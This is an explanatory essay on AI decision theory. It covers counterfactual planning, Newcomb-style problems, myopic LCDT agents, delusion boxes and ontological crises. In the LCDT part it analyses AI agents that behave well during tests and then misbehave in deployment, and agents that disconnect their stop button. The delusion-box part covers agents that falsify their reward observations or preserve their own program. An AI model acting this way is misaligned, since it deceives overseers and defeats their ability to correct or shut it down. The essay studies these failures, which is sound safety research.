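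An expected-utility planner doesn't need to know which explanation is true to choose a setting, because both settings fail half the time and so have the same expected utility either way. But someone trying to tell whether a particular failure came from a bad decision or bad luck does need to know.

The paper shows that a structural assumption can often supply an approximate answer. It assumes that the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces, like a boat's engine and a current. Let $\mu(a)$ be the outcome that an ordinary model predicts for action $a$, and $y$ the outcome observed after it. The estimate for another action $a'$ is

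$$\hat y(a')=y+\mu(a')-\mu(a).$$

If the boat heads north and ends up 3 metres east of the prediction, the method shifts its prediction for every other heading 3 metres east. The shifted predictions are exact if the disturbance shifts every outcome equally. Otherwise, under the paper's conditions, a shorter time between action and outcome reduces the average squared error, as a share of the variation due to the disturbance, with the square of that time.

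The researchers tested the method on images from physical simulators, where they could rerun an event with a different action and the same disturbance. On four simulators, the ordinary models accounted for 38 to 46 per cent of the variation in the true alternative outcomes. Adding the correction to the same models raised this to 86 to 96 per cent. On a simulated underwater vehicle, the corrected models reached 90 to 94 per cent but needed sixteen times as much data. The researchers also tested *hindsight planning*, which means finding the action that would have reached a goal in a past event. The corrected models succeeded in 35 to 69 per cent of events. A planner given the true simulator but not the observed outcome succeeded in 14 to 23 per cent.

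The method fails when the disturbance changes the strength of the action. Suppose motors deliver 80 per cent of the commanded force on average, but one worn motor delivers 60 per cent. A command of 10 produces 6 instead of the predicted 8. For a command of 20, the method subtracts the same 2 from the prediction of 16 and gets 14, but the motor would have delivered 12. Collisions also cause errors, because a slightly different action may miss the obstacle.

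These results come from replaying observed events, with actions drawn at random from the whole range to guarantee coverage. A planner choosing its next action has not yet seen an outcome that could correct its prediction. The method also would not let the interlock agent predict what its machine produces when it works after a press, because the ordinary model would still have to supply $\mu$ for an action the agent has never taken in that situation.

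## Do causal and updateless decision theory also plan in a world that is not actual?

To choose between options, an agent has to predict what each would lead to, including the ones it rejects and whose outcomes it never sees. A walker who decides to take an umbrella must first work out how the walk would go without it, and that walk never happens. So even an agent whose designer wants its planning model to be true must describe some worlds that will not be actual.

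*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a procedure that the main decision theories share. The agent has a model of the world as it believes it to be. For each action, it edits a copy of this model to show what the world would be like if it took that action, and calculates its expected utility in that copy. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares call an edited copy a *hypothetical* and compare it to notes on scratch paper, which the agent uses without believing them. The theories disagree about what else in the copy should change along with the action.

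### Cutting the action off from its causes

Causal decision theory changes the action and its effects and leaves everything else alone. In a causal graph, this is an intervention on the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the idea to a letter of 1972, in which Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability that a result would follow if the agent acted, in place of the probability of the result given the news that the agent acts. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this suggestion in 1978. In 1981 David Lewis gave a version that needs only ordinary probabilities:

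$$EU(A)=\sum_i P(K_i)\,U(K_i\ \&\ A).$$

Each $K_i$ is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. The agent can't affect which hypothesis is true, so $P(K_i)$ is the same for every action. James Joyce proved in 1999 that one set of axioms about preferences supports both causal decision theory and its main rival, depending on how one interprets the probabilities. Both theories value an imagined world in the same way, but they differ on which worlds the agent should imagine.

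If the world is deterministic, the past and the laws of nature fix every action. Had the agent acted differently, either the past would have been different or a law would have failed. Neither seems right, and according to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, many people think that accepting either causes trouble for causal decision theory. J. Dmitri Gallow proposed a theory in 2023 meant to avoid both, but Schwarz is not convinced. In the PhilArchive abstract of *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), Arif Ahmed argues that causal decision theory can escape his example only through a change that implies incompatibilism, the view that nobody acts freely in a deterministic world.

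For most choices the puzzle makes no practical difference. A model that cuts the walker's decision off from its causes gives the right answer about the umbrella, even if something in the walker's brain had already determined the decision.

### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 Robert Nozick published a problem in which the choice depends heavily on what the agent holds fixed when it compares its options. An agent faces a transparent box containing \$1,000 and an opaque box. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. Her predictions are right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make.

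Evidential decision theory treats the action as a piece of news and conditions on it, so the correlation between action and prediction stays in the model. If the agent takes only the opaque box, it is 99 per cent likely to be full. The two options are worth

$$0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000=990{,}000$$

for one box, and

$$0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000+0.99\times 1{,}000=11{,}000$$

for both. An evidential agent therefore takes one box.

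A causal agent reasons that its choice can't affect what the predictor did earlier. Let $p$ be its probability that the opaque box is full. In its hypotheticals, $p$ is the same for both options, so taking only the opaque box is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000$. The agent therefore takes both boxes, whatever $p$ is.

If the causal agent knows how it reasons, it will expect the predictor to have foreseen its choice, and its $p$ will be 0.01. It then values taking both boxes at \$11,000, which is what agents that take both get on average, so its model is accurate about the option it chooses. The dispute is about taking one box, which it values at \$10,000, although agents that do so average \$990,000. The causal agent's valuation assumes that if it took one box, the predictor would almost certainly have been wrong, even though the predictor is nearly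 always right.

### What each side can say for itself

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has gone and the money is already in place. Together, the boxes hold \$1,001,000 if the opaque box is full and \$1,000 if it is empty, so leaving the transparent box gives up \$1,000 either way. One-boxers do end up richer, but causal theorists reply that the predictor set out to reward an irrational choice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can also accept that a rational person who knew the problem was coming would cultivate a disposition to take one box, though they would still call the act itself irrational.

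A medical case shows why they distrust correlations that the agent doesn't cause. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. The cancer develops in 99 per cent of people with the lesion and 1 per cent of people without it. Smoking itself is harmless and is worth 1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth 1,000,000. If 90 per cent of smokers but only 10 per cent of non-smokers have the lesion, an evidential agent values smoking at 109,000 and abstaining at 892,000. It therefore abstains and gives up the 1,000, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent the cancer.

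Some evidential theorists answer that the agent will already have noticed its craving, so smoking is no further evidence of a lesion. That reply doesn't help with another example from Yudkowsky and Soares. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her \$1,000,000. An honest predictor writes to her that either the house has no termites and she will pay him \$1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she won't pay. An evidential agent pays, because paying would prove that the house has no termites. But people who would pay have termites as often as people who would refuse, and they lose \$1,000 whenever such a letter arrives.

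The argument for taking one box starts with how much money each choice earns. Before the prediction, a causal agent would pay up to \$979,000, the difference between the two averages, for a device that forced it to take only one box, but it would pay nothing for a device that stopped it smoking. So even by its own reckoning the predictor is not like the lesion, and advocates of one-boxing ask why an agent should need a device to make the choice it can see would earn more.

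Causal theory also gives strange advice in a problem that Gibbard and Harper took from an old story. Death has predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a cost of \$1,000, and it values survival at \$1,000,000. It knows that Death's predictions are never wrong, so it knows it will die in whichever city it chooses. But in the hypotheticals it uses to compare the cities, Death's location does not change with the agent's choice. If the agent thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, each city seems to offer an even chance of survival.

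Now somebody offers to sell the agent, for \$1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. Letting the coin decide would raise the agent's chance of survival from zero to one half. But in the causal hypotheticals the chance is already one half without the coin, so the agent declines. The model it plans in contradicts what it believes about the action it is going to take.

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow defends causal decision theory against related cases in which the agent knows in advance how its choice will turn out. He argues that these cases raise no new problem for the theory, and that some of them are problems for theories of counterfactuals, which say what would be true if things were different. If he is right, causal theorists may need a better account of counterfactuals but can keep their rule for choosing.

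Everyday experience does little to settle the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the theories agree whenever the agent's action causes everything that correlates with it, as in most ordinary decisions. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, likewise concludes that we can't use intuitions about familiar decisions to choose between causal and evidential theory.

### Choosing the output of a procedure

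Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, also intervenes on a model. Where a causal agent directly sets its physical action in the model, a functional agent sets the output of its decision procedure, which also changes everything that depends on that output, including an accurate prediction of it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but if one displays 7,336 for a certain sum, so will the other.

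In Newcomb's problem, a functional agent calculates the same expected utilities as an evidential agent, \$990,000 for taking one box and \$11,000 for taking both, so it takes one box. In the medical case it smokes, because whether it has the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of its decision. It also refuses to pay the letter-writer.

The same reasoning applies to some ordinary group decisions. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes an election that one candidate lost by 50,220 votes to 50,833, so one more vote would not have changed the result. But suppose 700 of her supporters used the same reasoning to decide whether to vote. A functional agent among them would treat its conclusion as settling all 700 votes, enough for her to win.

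Functional decision theory's hypotheticals are further from the actual world than those of causal decision theory. A procedure's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum on the calculators, so a functional agent that considers a different output is imagining something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, or a method for finding what depends on a procedure's output. They give the agent a graph of these dependencies but don't say where it comes from. Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and wrote in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he thinks their account is wrong.

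Functional decision theory also recommends choices that many people find hard to accept. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The first holds \$1,000, and the predictor puts \$1,000,000 in the second only if she expects the agent to leave the \$1,000 after seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full. Causal and evidential agents take both boxes, but a functional agent takes only the \$1,000,000.

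Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent inclined to take both boxes will usually find the second box empty. An evidential agent would even pay for a blindfold, because it would take one box if it couldn't see the money, and a predictor who foresaw this would fill that box. They also compare the case to that of a traveller dying in a desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue him only if he will really pay her \$1,000 once they reach the city. Many people think he should pay even though he is safe by then. This case has the same structure as the transparent boxes, and it is hard to explain why one should pay the driver but take both boxes.

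### Counterfactual mugging

Updateless decision theory applies this idea to everything the agent might learn. The agent does not revise its probabilities and then choose an action. It chooses a whole policy by the probabilities it had at the start, and carries out whatever that policy prescribes for the situation it is in:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\sum_w P_0(w)\,U(w,\pi).$$

Here $w$ ranges over possible worlds, $P_0$ gives their probabilities before the agent observes anything, and $U(w,\pi)$ is the utility of following policy $\pi$ in world $w$. Savage's idealised person also chose one policy for life, but in his problems nobody predicted that policy.

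*Counterfactual mugging* separates updateless theory from both causal and evidential theory. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for \$100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent \$10,000, provided she predicts that it would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and she asks for the money.

A causal or evidential agent now compares losing \$100 with losing nothing, and refuses. An updateless agent values the policy of paying as it would have before the toss,

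$$0.5\times 10{,}000-0.5\times 100=4{,}950,$$

and the policy of refusing at 0. It hands over the \$100, knowing that the coin landed tails and that the \$10,000 will never arrive. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. With payments of this size, paying is the better policy in advance if she is right more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

The case for paying is much like the case for one-boxing. Anyone who heard about the game before the toss would want to be someone who pays, and agents that pay come out far ahead on average over many such games. The same pattern appears in games without strange predictors. Suppose Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If the card is low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs 25 cents if Bob has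 learned nothing from her silence. But if she shows every low card, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and a high card will cost her a dollar. Always hiding the card costs 25 cents on average, while showing low cards costs 50. When Alice hides a low card, she gives up 25 cents to reduce what she would have lost with a high card, even though she knows her card is low. People who want to keep secrets do the same when they decline to answer a question whose true answer would be harmless.

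The case against paying is that the coin has already landed, and the agent knows that no world exists in which this payment earns anything. A causal theorist can again separate the disposition from the act, and say that becoming someone who pays was wise but paying is still a waste of \$100. Alice has an ordinary reason to hide her card if she will play with Bob again, because he will remember what she did, but someone who faces the mugger only once has no such reason to pay.

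The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise that treats paying as cooperation with one's past self rather than a demand of decision theory. This keeps the recommendation to pay and makes it sound less odd, but it doesn't persuade someone who feels no obligation to a past self that never actually promised anything.

Updateless decision theory requires the agent's earlier self to have a probability and a policy for every situation that could arise. This is difficult in practice because an agent that is part of its world will meet situations its earlier self never thought of, and so had no policy for.

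### Probabilities as degrees of caring

After the coin lands tails, the updateless agent still gives the heads world a weight of one half in its calculation. The weight can't be a belief about which world is actual, since the agent knows the coin landed tails. Some people who favour updateless theory therefore interpret the weight as how much the agent cares about what happens in the heads world.

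This is mathematically possible because expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility, which is also why bets alone could not separate beliefs from values. On this reading, an agent that pays the mugger knows how the coin landed. It gives up \$100 in the tails world to have \$10,000 in the heads world, and it will do so if it cares about the heads world more than one hundredth as much as the tails world. An agent that refuses cares only about worlds that fit what it has seen.

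Updateless agents can still learn from experience in the ordinary way. If an agent sees the coin land tails and then bets on tomorrow's weather, its bet makes no difference in worlds where the coin landed heads. Those worlds add the same amount to the value of every option, so the agent chooses as if it had ruled them out. It chooses differently from an updating agent only when something in the heads worlds depends on what it would do after tails, as the mugger's payment does.

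But evidence cannot show that a degree of caring is mistaken, as it can with a belief. An agent that cares almost entirely about worlds where fire doesn't burn would be strange and would not survive long, but it would not be wrong about anything. If an agent's starting probabilities are degrees of caring, choosing them would be part of choosing its goals.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows its own program can choose wrongly even in a trivial problem. Suppose it can take \$5 or \$10 and wants as much money as possible. It decides by searching for proofs about how much each choice would earn. It takes the \$5 if it proves that doing so earns more than taking the \$10, and otherwise it takes the \$10.

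Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the \$5 it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10 it gets nothing". Suppose that the agent finds a proof of $P$. It will then take the \$5 and get \$5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is true as well, because standard logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the \$10. So if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$ is true, and the agent can prove this much about itself. Löb's theorem in mathematical logic does the rest:

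$$\text{if one can prove}\ \ (\Box P\rightarrow P),\ \ \text{one can prove}\ P,$$

where $\Box P$ means that $P$ is provable. An agent that searches for long enough will therefore prove $P$ and take the \$5.

The agent makes no logical mistake, and thinking longer only makes the result more certain. Experience won't correct the agent either, because it never takes the \$10.

Leaving an agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour doesn't always help. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that chooses between \$1 and \$100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses its choice, and it then needs a medical check that costs \$1,000. An evidential agent that nearly always takes the \$1 will infer that if it takes the \$100, a cosmic ray has hit it and it will lose \$900 overall. So it keeps taking the \$1, which keeps the inference true.

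An agent that occasionally acted at random, at moments it couldn't foresee, would learn that \$100 is usually worth just \$100. But random trials mislead the agent when other people respond to its regular behavior. For example, an agent might want a job as a security guard from an employer who can read its program. Stealing at random on rare occasions may benefit the agent, because the employer couldn't have predicted those thefts. But if the agent learned from this to steal as a policy, the employer would not hire it.

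A causal agent avoids the trap in both money examples. It sets its action to "take the \$10" directly and works out what follows, ignoring what would have led it to take that action. Holtman's planner does the same when it tries out every action in its planning model, provided that its prediction function uses the action. A functional agent is more vulnerable to the trap, because it has to suppose that its own program gives an output that it doesn't give, and in standard logic anything follows from a falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical difficulty, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may be false. The comparison seems fair for an agent that hasn't yet worked out what it will do, but weaker for one that already knows.

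### An agent that believes it influences nobody

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Hubinger and Shimi change causal decision theory to rule out AI systems that deceive their overseers. Deception is hard to define and may be impossible to detect in a very capable system, so they look for a broader restriction that excludes it along with some harmless behaviour. Their agent, which uses "lonely" causal decision theory, plans as if its decision had no influence on any other agent's decision or on its own later decisions.

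To get this result, the agent starts with an accurate causal graph in which the nodes that stand for agents' decisions are labeled. It deletes the last arrow on every path from its present decision to another decision. Each decision that has lost an arrow gets a fixed probability distribution, based on what the agent was expected to do before it chose. The agent then picks the best action in the edited graph. It makes these cuts only when it decides, so it can keep learning how people actually react to it. Holtman, in a comment on the LCDT post, classed this agent as a counterfactual planner for that reason.

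One of their test problems shows what the edit is for. An agent can't tell whether it is being tested or is in real use. If it misbehaves in the test, it gains 1 and its overseers stop it. If it behaves well, it goes on to real use, where misbehaving gains 4 and behaving well gains nothing. Take the version with one test and one real occasion. An agent that misbehaves with probability $d$ on each occasion gains on average

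$$d+4d(1-d),$$

which is highest, at about 1.56, when $d=5/8$. The agent with the best policy therefore passes the test three times in eight and then may do harm.

An LCDT agent assumes that nothing it does in the test can affect its overseers, so it chooses based only on real use, where misbehaving is better. It therefore always misbehaves, which reveals its bad goals in the test every time, and it gains only 1. Hubinger and Shimi want an agent with bad goals to have no reason to hide them until its developers have stopped looking. They don't claim that their theory gives an agent good goals.

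Whether an agent interferes with its stop button depends on which causal links its planning model cuts. Suppose the machine from the three-round example runs by itself after round 1, so the agent makes no later decisions. The agent can spend round 1 working, talking its operators out of pressing the button, or disconnecting the wire behind it. In the LCDT model, talking has no effect on the operators, who still press six times in ten, so it is worth $0.4\times 20=8$ units, less than the 18 that working brings. Disconnecting the wire is still worth 20, because its effect on production doesn't pass through anyone's decision, so the agent disconnects it. Holtman's interlock agent would leave the wire alone, because its planning model leaves out the effects of the press.

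An agent that believes it can't influence anyone is also bad at many useful jobs. Hubinger and Shimi acknowledge that it wouldn't ask a person to open a door, because it would expect the request to have no effect. Holtman adds that if a person in the agent's environment directly supplies its rewards, every policy looks equally good to it, and it stops responding to the rewards. The agent may even be willing to delete its own program to free disk space, since in its model its later decisions will be the same either way. Hubinger replies that such an agent would do the same in testing, where its developers could correct it, but this works only if the tests include the situations in which the agent would fail.

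The edited model can also be incoherent. Suppose the agent burns a kite that somebody was about to fly. The kite is gone from the model, but the person's decision to fly it doesn't depend on the fire, so in the model they still make the motions of steering it. Holtman pictures someone holding a string with nothing on the end and making all the right gestures. A causal model will still calculate a value for burning the kite, but that value may be useless as a guide. His own designs usually change only how the model represents the agent's program, which leaves the rest of the imagined world intact.

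The protection disappears if the labels are wrong. An agent that models a person as a collection of moving parts, none of them labelled an agent, will find nothing to cut and can plan to deceive that person, as any other causal agent can. Hubinger and Shimi suggest that a system trained on human language might learn to recognise agents as people do, but leave this as an open problem.

They think an LCDT agent would be most useful for imitation. Their main example is imitating an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. An agent that only has to predict the answer doesn't need to influence anyone, and an LCDT agent has no reason to make its task easier by changing the people it imitates. But if those people would deceive, an accurate imitation of them will deceive too.

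### Valuing the options and changing the winner

Causal, functional and updateless agents imagine worlds that aren't actual to find out what their options are worth to them. The three theories disagree about which imagined world gives the right value. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a causal agent gets a value wrong because it imagines a reliable predictor failing. Causal theorists reply that the value is right because it reflects what the act will bring the agent.

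Hubinger, Shimi and Holtman do not object to the accurate model in this way. In the stop-button example, blocking the button has the highest expected utility in the accurate model, and Holtman's design is meant to keep the agent from choosing it. He justifies the false values by their benefit to the people around the agent, who keep a working stop button.

The agents also differ in whether they get what they expect. A causal agent in Newcomb's problem does on average, and so does an updateless agent over many rounds of the mugging. Holtman's agent, which plans with a false model of the stop button, regularly gets less than it expects, and this is part of the design. A causal agent can also expect too much, as it does when it turns down the coin in Damascus, but critics count this against causal decision theory.

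A counterfactual planner still needs a decision theory to compare options inside its false model. Holtman's diagrams compare them causally, by setting each action directly. This is enough when the operators only watch the agent and decide whether to press the button. If the operators could read the agent's program and predict its behavior before deciding whether to install a button, the designer would also have to choose whether the agent should plan as if their prediction depended on its decision.

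## Does the utility function refer to the model or to the world?

An agent's decision theory determines which imagined worlds it compares, and its utility function scores them. Suppose a designer wants a machine to make as many units as possible. Every round, a counter at the end of the production line sends the machine a number, which the machine uses to update a stored estimate of its output. The designer could have the machine maximise the number of units made, the counter's number or the stored estimate. These three goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the counter works and the machine can't interfere with it or with its own memory. Once the machine can interfere with either, the goals lead to different behaviour.

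### What a utility function can depend on

The forum post *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies agents by the inputs of their utility functions. It assumes a boundary between the agent and its environment, with observations coming in and actions going out. A utility function can depend on states of the environment, observations, the agent's internal states, its actions, or a mixture of these.

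| Utility depends on | In the example | A shortcut that would satisfy the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | Units made | None that leaves out the units |
| Observations | The counter's number | Making the counter send a higher number |
| Internal states | The stored estimate | Writing a higher number into memory |
| Actions | Pressing the start switch | Pressing the switch of a broken machine |

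An agent's model of the world is one of its internal states, so "utility over the model" can mean two things. If the model stores an estimate of how many units there are, a utility function can depend on the number in memory or on the units it describes. The machine can overwrite the number without making any units.

An agent's behaviour often doesn't show which type of utility function it has. A thermostat responds only to the temperature around its sensor, and each reading puts it in a matching internal state, so we can describe it equally well as valuing readings or internal states. An agent that doesn't know it could fool its sensors behaves the same whether it values its observations or the environment. Even a woman who refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality might value only her observations, if she strongly disliked seeing herself go in. But it is simpler to say that she cares about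 the world, and the post recommends choosing the simplest description.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which agents would falsify their own observations if they could. They based four agents on AIXI and gave each a *delusion box*, a device between the environment and the agent's sensors that runs any program the agent chooses:

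$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t).$$

Here $o^e_t$ is the observation the environment sends, $d_t$ is the agent's program for the box, and $o_t$ is what the agent receives. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

The *reinforcement-learning agent* gets a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to make every reward 1. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it would get by leaving the box alone. Suppose, to make the box look as bad as possible, that if there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing and ordinary behaviour earns the full reward. Using the box is then worth at least $P$, and leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box once

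$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r},$$

which is two thirds if the average reward is 0.5.

The *goal-seeking agent* gets utility once, when its observations satisfy a goal, and that utility halves with every step the agent takes to get there. It programs the box to show the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal. If that sequence has three observations and reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps, the agent will use the box even if it thinks the chance that the box works is only about 1 in 128. The *prediction-seeking agent* gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly, so it programs the box to show a sequence that is easy to predict.

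Only the *knowledge-seeking agent* has a reason to avoid the box. Its utility increases with the number of possible environments its observations rule out. It can't learn about the environment from observations it wrote itself, so using the box wastes opportunities to learn. Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments rather than full proofs. For the knowledge-seeking agent, they argue only that a version that already knows the true environment will not use the box constantly.

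All four utility functions depend only on the agent's history of observations and actions. But an agent that values observations deceives itself only when false observations score at least as well as true ones and are easier to get. The knowledge-seeking agent's goal doesn't have this weakness, but few owners would want a machine that only learns.

Self-deception also doesn't make an agent passive. In a second version of the problem, the environment can change the agent's program. The box already gives the reinforcement-learning agent full reward, so it can lose reward only if its program is changed so that it stops using the box. Ring and Orseau argue that, under some simplifying conditions, its best behaviour is that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own program.

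### Computing utility from a learned model

In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed a utility function that looks past the observations. His agent first finds the most probable model of its environment, given its history $h$ so far:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q),$$

where $q$ runs over possible models and $\rho(q)$ is the prior probability of each. To score a possible future history $h'$, the agent asks what this model implies about the hidden states of the environment, $z$, and averages the utility of those states:

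$$u(h')=\sum_z P\big(z\mid h',\lambda(h)\big)\,U(z).$$

Suppose our machine has a delusion box. It has learned that the counter's number equals its output unless the box replaces the number. If the machine works and receives a 10, its model implies that it made 10 units, which are worth 10. If it stands idle, programs the box to show 1,000 and receives 1,000, its model implies that the number came from the box and that the machine made nothing. This future is worth 0, so the machine chooses to work. The formula also covers units that the machine never counts. If production fails one round in ten, a round of work is worth 9 even if the machine never looks at the counter.

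The difficulty is now writing $U(z)$. The designer knows what a unit is, but the agent learns its own model, whose variables may have no labels. Hibbard therefore suggests defining utility by a procedure that the agent applies to whatever model it learns. Such a procedure could easily pick the wrong variable. If the counter has never been wrong, its reading has always equaled the number of units, so past examples can't show which of the two the designer meant. If the procedure picks the reading, the agent uses the delusion box.

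Another weakness is that the most probable model may be false. The model also changes as the agent learns, and the utility function changes with it. The function an agent plans with now may therefore conflict with the one it will have later. Hibbard warned that an agent's utility function could become inconsistent with its definition, and proposed that agents also model themselves to avoid this.

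### Does the agent care only about its model?

Some critics think no such construction can work. They argue that an agent knows about the world only through its model, so for the agent, achieving a goal just means getting the model to show that the goal has been achieved. If the agent can edit its model, doing so will be the easiest way to achieve any goal.

The forum post *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* replies that this argument confuses two ways of choosing. Let $m$ be the agent's present model, $s'$ the future state of the world, and $\hat s'$ the state that the agent's future model will describe. An agent can pick the action $a$ that maximises

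$$\mathbb{E}_m[U(s')\mid a]\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}_m[U(\hat s')\mid a].$$

Both agents use their current model to make predictions, but the left-hand agent predicts how many units there will be, while the right-hand agent predicts how many units it will believe there are. The difference becomes clear when each agent has a chance to corrupt its own model.

| Option | Units made | Units the machine will believe it made |
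|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 10 |
| Edit its memory to show 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Work faster with the counter switched off | 12 | 0 |

An agent that maximises units works with the counter off, even though it knows it will later think it made nothing, whereas an agent that maximises perceived units edits its memory. Both accept every number in the table and differ only in which column they maximise. The agent that maximises units can tell that editing its memory would create a false belief, because its present model is still accurate.

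The same reply applies to an agent that can rewrite its utility function to return high scores, if it judges the result by its current function, as in current-reward-function optimisation.

The critics are right that the agent has only its model to go by. If the machine's present model wrongly predicts that typing 1,000 into memory creates 1,000 units, the machine will type it whichever column it maximises. If someone else has already corrupted its memory, it will calculate from the false record and may stop working. But an agent can be mistaken about how to get what it wants and still want something outside its model. The walker with the wrong weather forecast wanted to stay dry, and would not have been satisfied with a forecast of sunshine while getting wet.

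Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that the two formulas take $U(s')$ for granted. They show that an agent can have preferences about the world, but not how a designer who wants a system to maximise the temperature of a room can specify the temperature rather than some proxy for it.

Holtman's stop-button agent ranks policies by the units its planning model predicts they will produce, and gives no weight to what it will later believe about its output. So although the agent calculates in a false model, its preferences are not about that model.

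### When the model's vocabulary changes

A utility function that correctly refers to something in the agent's current model can still lose its meaning when the agent adopts a better model. Suppose an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. The agent has to translate its goal into the new model before it can use that model to pursue it.

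An agent that values only its observations avoids the crisis because the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers want the agent to change the environment, and it may instead manipulate any signal that stands for those changes. Defining utility by observations therefore risks the delusion box. A designer can instead define utility by the contents of a model, but then has to translate the utility function whenever the model changes.

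De Blanc's method looks for the translation that makes the two models most alike. It applies to models with finitely many hidden states. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be tables of the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$ in the old and new models, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be tables of what the agent would see in each state. The method chooses a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones, and a map $\psi$ from old states to new ones, to minimise

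$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of the tables. The product $\psi T_0^x\phi$ means translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of the action there, and translating the result back. If the translation is good, this gives nearly the same prediction as the new model does directly. The last two terms require the two models to agree about what the agent will see.

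In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search program, run ten times from random starting points, found the following translation.

| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
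|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell it corresponds to | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | about 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The utility of a new cell is the average utility of the old cells it corresponds to:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_i \phi(i\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(i).$$

The agent should therefore still stand at the right end. The middle cell is harder to translate because it is two steps from both ends, and neither old inner cell was. The program splits it almost evenly between those two old cells. If the goal had been to stand in the old third cell, as in the last row, the agent would now go to the fourth cell.

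De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also depends only on how states behave and what the agent can observe in them. Suppose the old model distinguishes a genuine painting from a perfect copy, but nothing the agent can do or observe depends on the difference. Swapping the two leaves every term in the formula unchanged, so the method can't determine which one the owner wanted to keep.

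### Human goals and human models

The same difficulty arises when an AI system tries to pursue a person's goals, because those goals are defined in the person's model and the system has its own. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, describes the person as an expected-utility agent whose utility depends on *latent variables*, which the person infers but does not directly observe, such as whether a stranger is happy. People want strangers to be happy, not just to seem happy. But "happy" is a variable in a human model, and the system's model may not contain it.

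Suppose the system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a massacre that no newspaper has reported, and the person doesn't notice it. In another, the massacre is in the news, and the person ranks that world low. The system may conclude that people mind the reports rather than the massacres. If it acted on that conclusion, it would raise the person's estimate of utility without raising the utility itself, as the machine did to its own estimate by editing its memory.

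Asking people to rank the system's actions doesn't solve the problem, because they can't predict most of the consequences. Some actions may not even fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a medieval farmer's. We also can't learn from people's choices how much they care about anyone those choices never affect.

A system that plans in the human model will predict badly wherever that model is wrong, but the system's own model may not contain the things people value. Wentworth's problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to each latent variable. This seems possible for trees, because examining one tree helps us predict what others are like, and a very different mind could discover the same pattern. If somebody values the happiness of ghosts, there is probably nothing to find. De Blanc's procedure would still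 return its best translation, although a very poor fit would be a warning sign.

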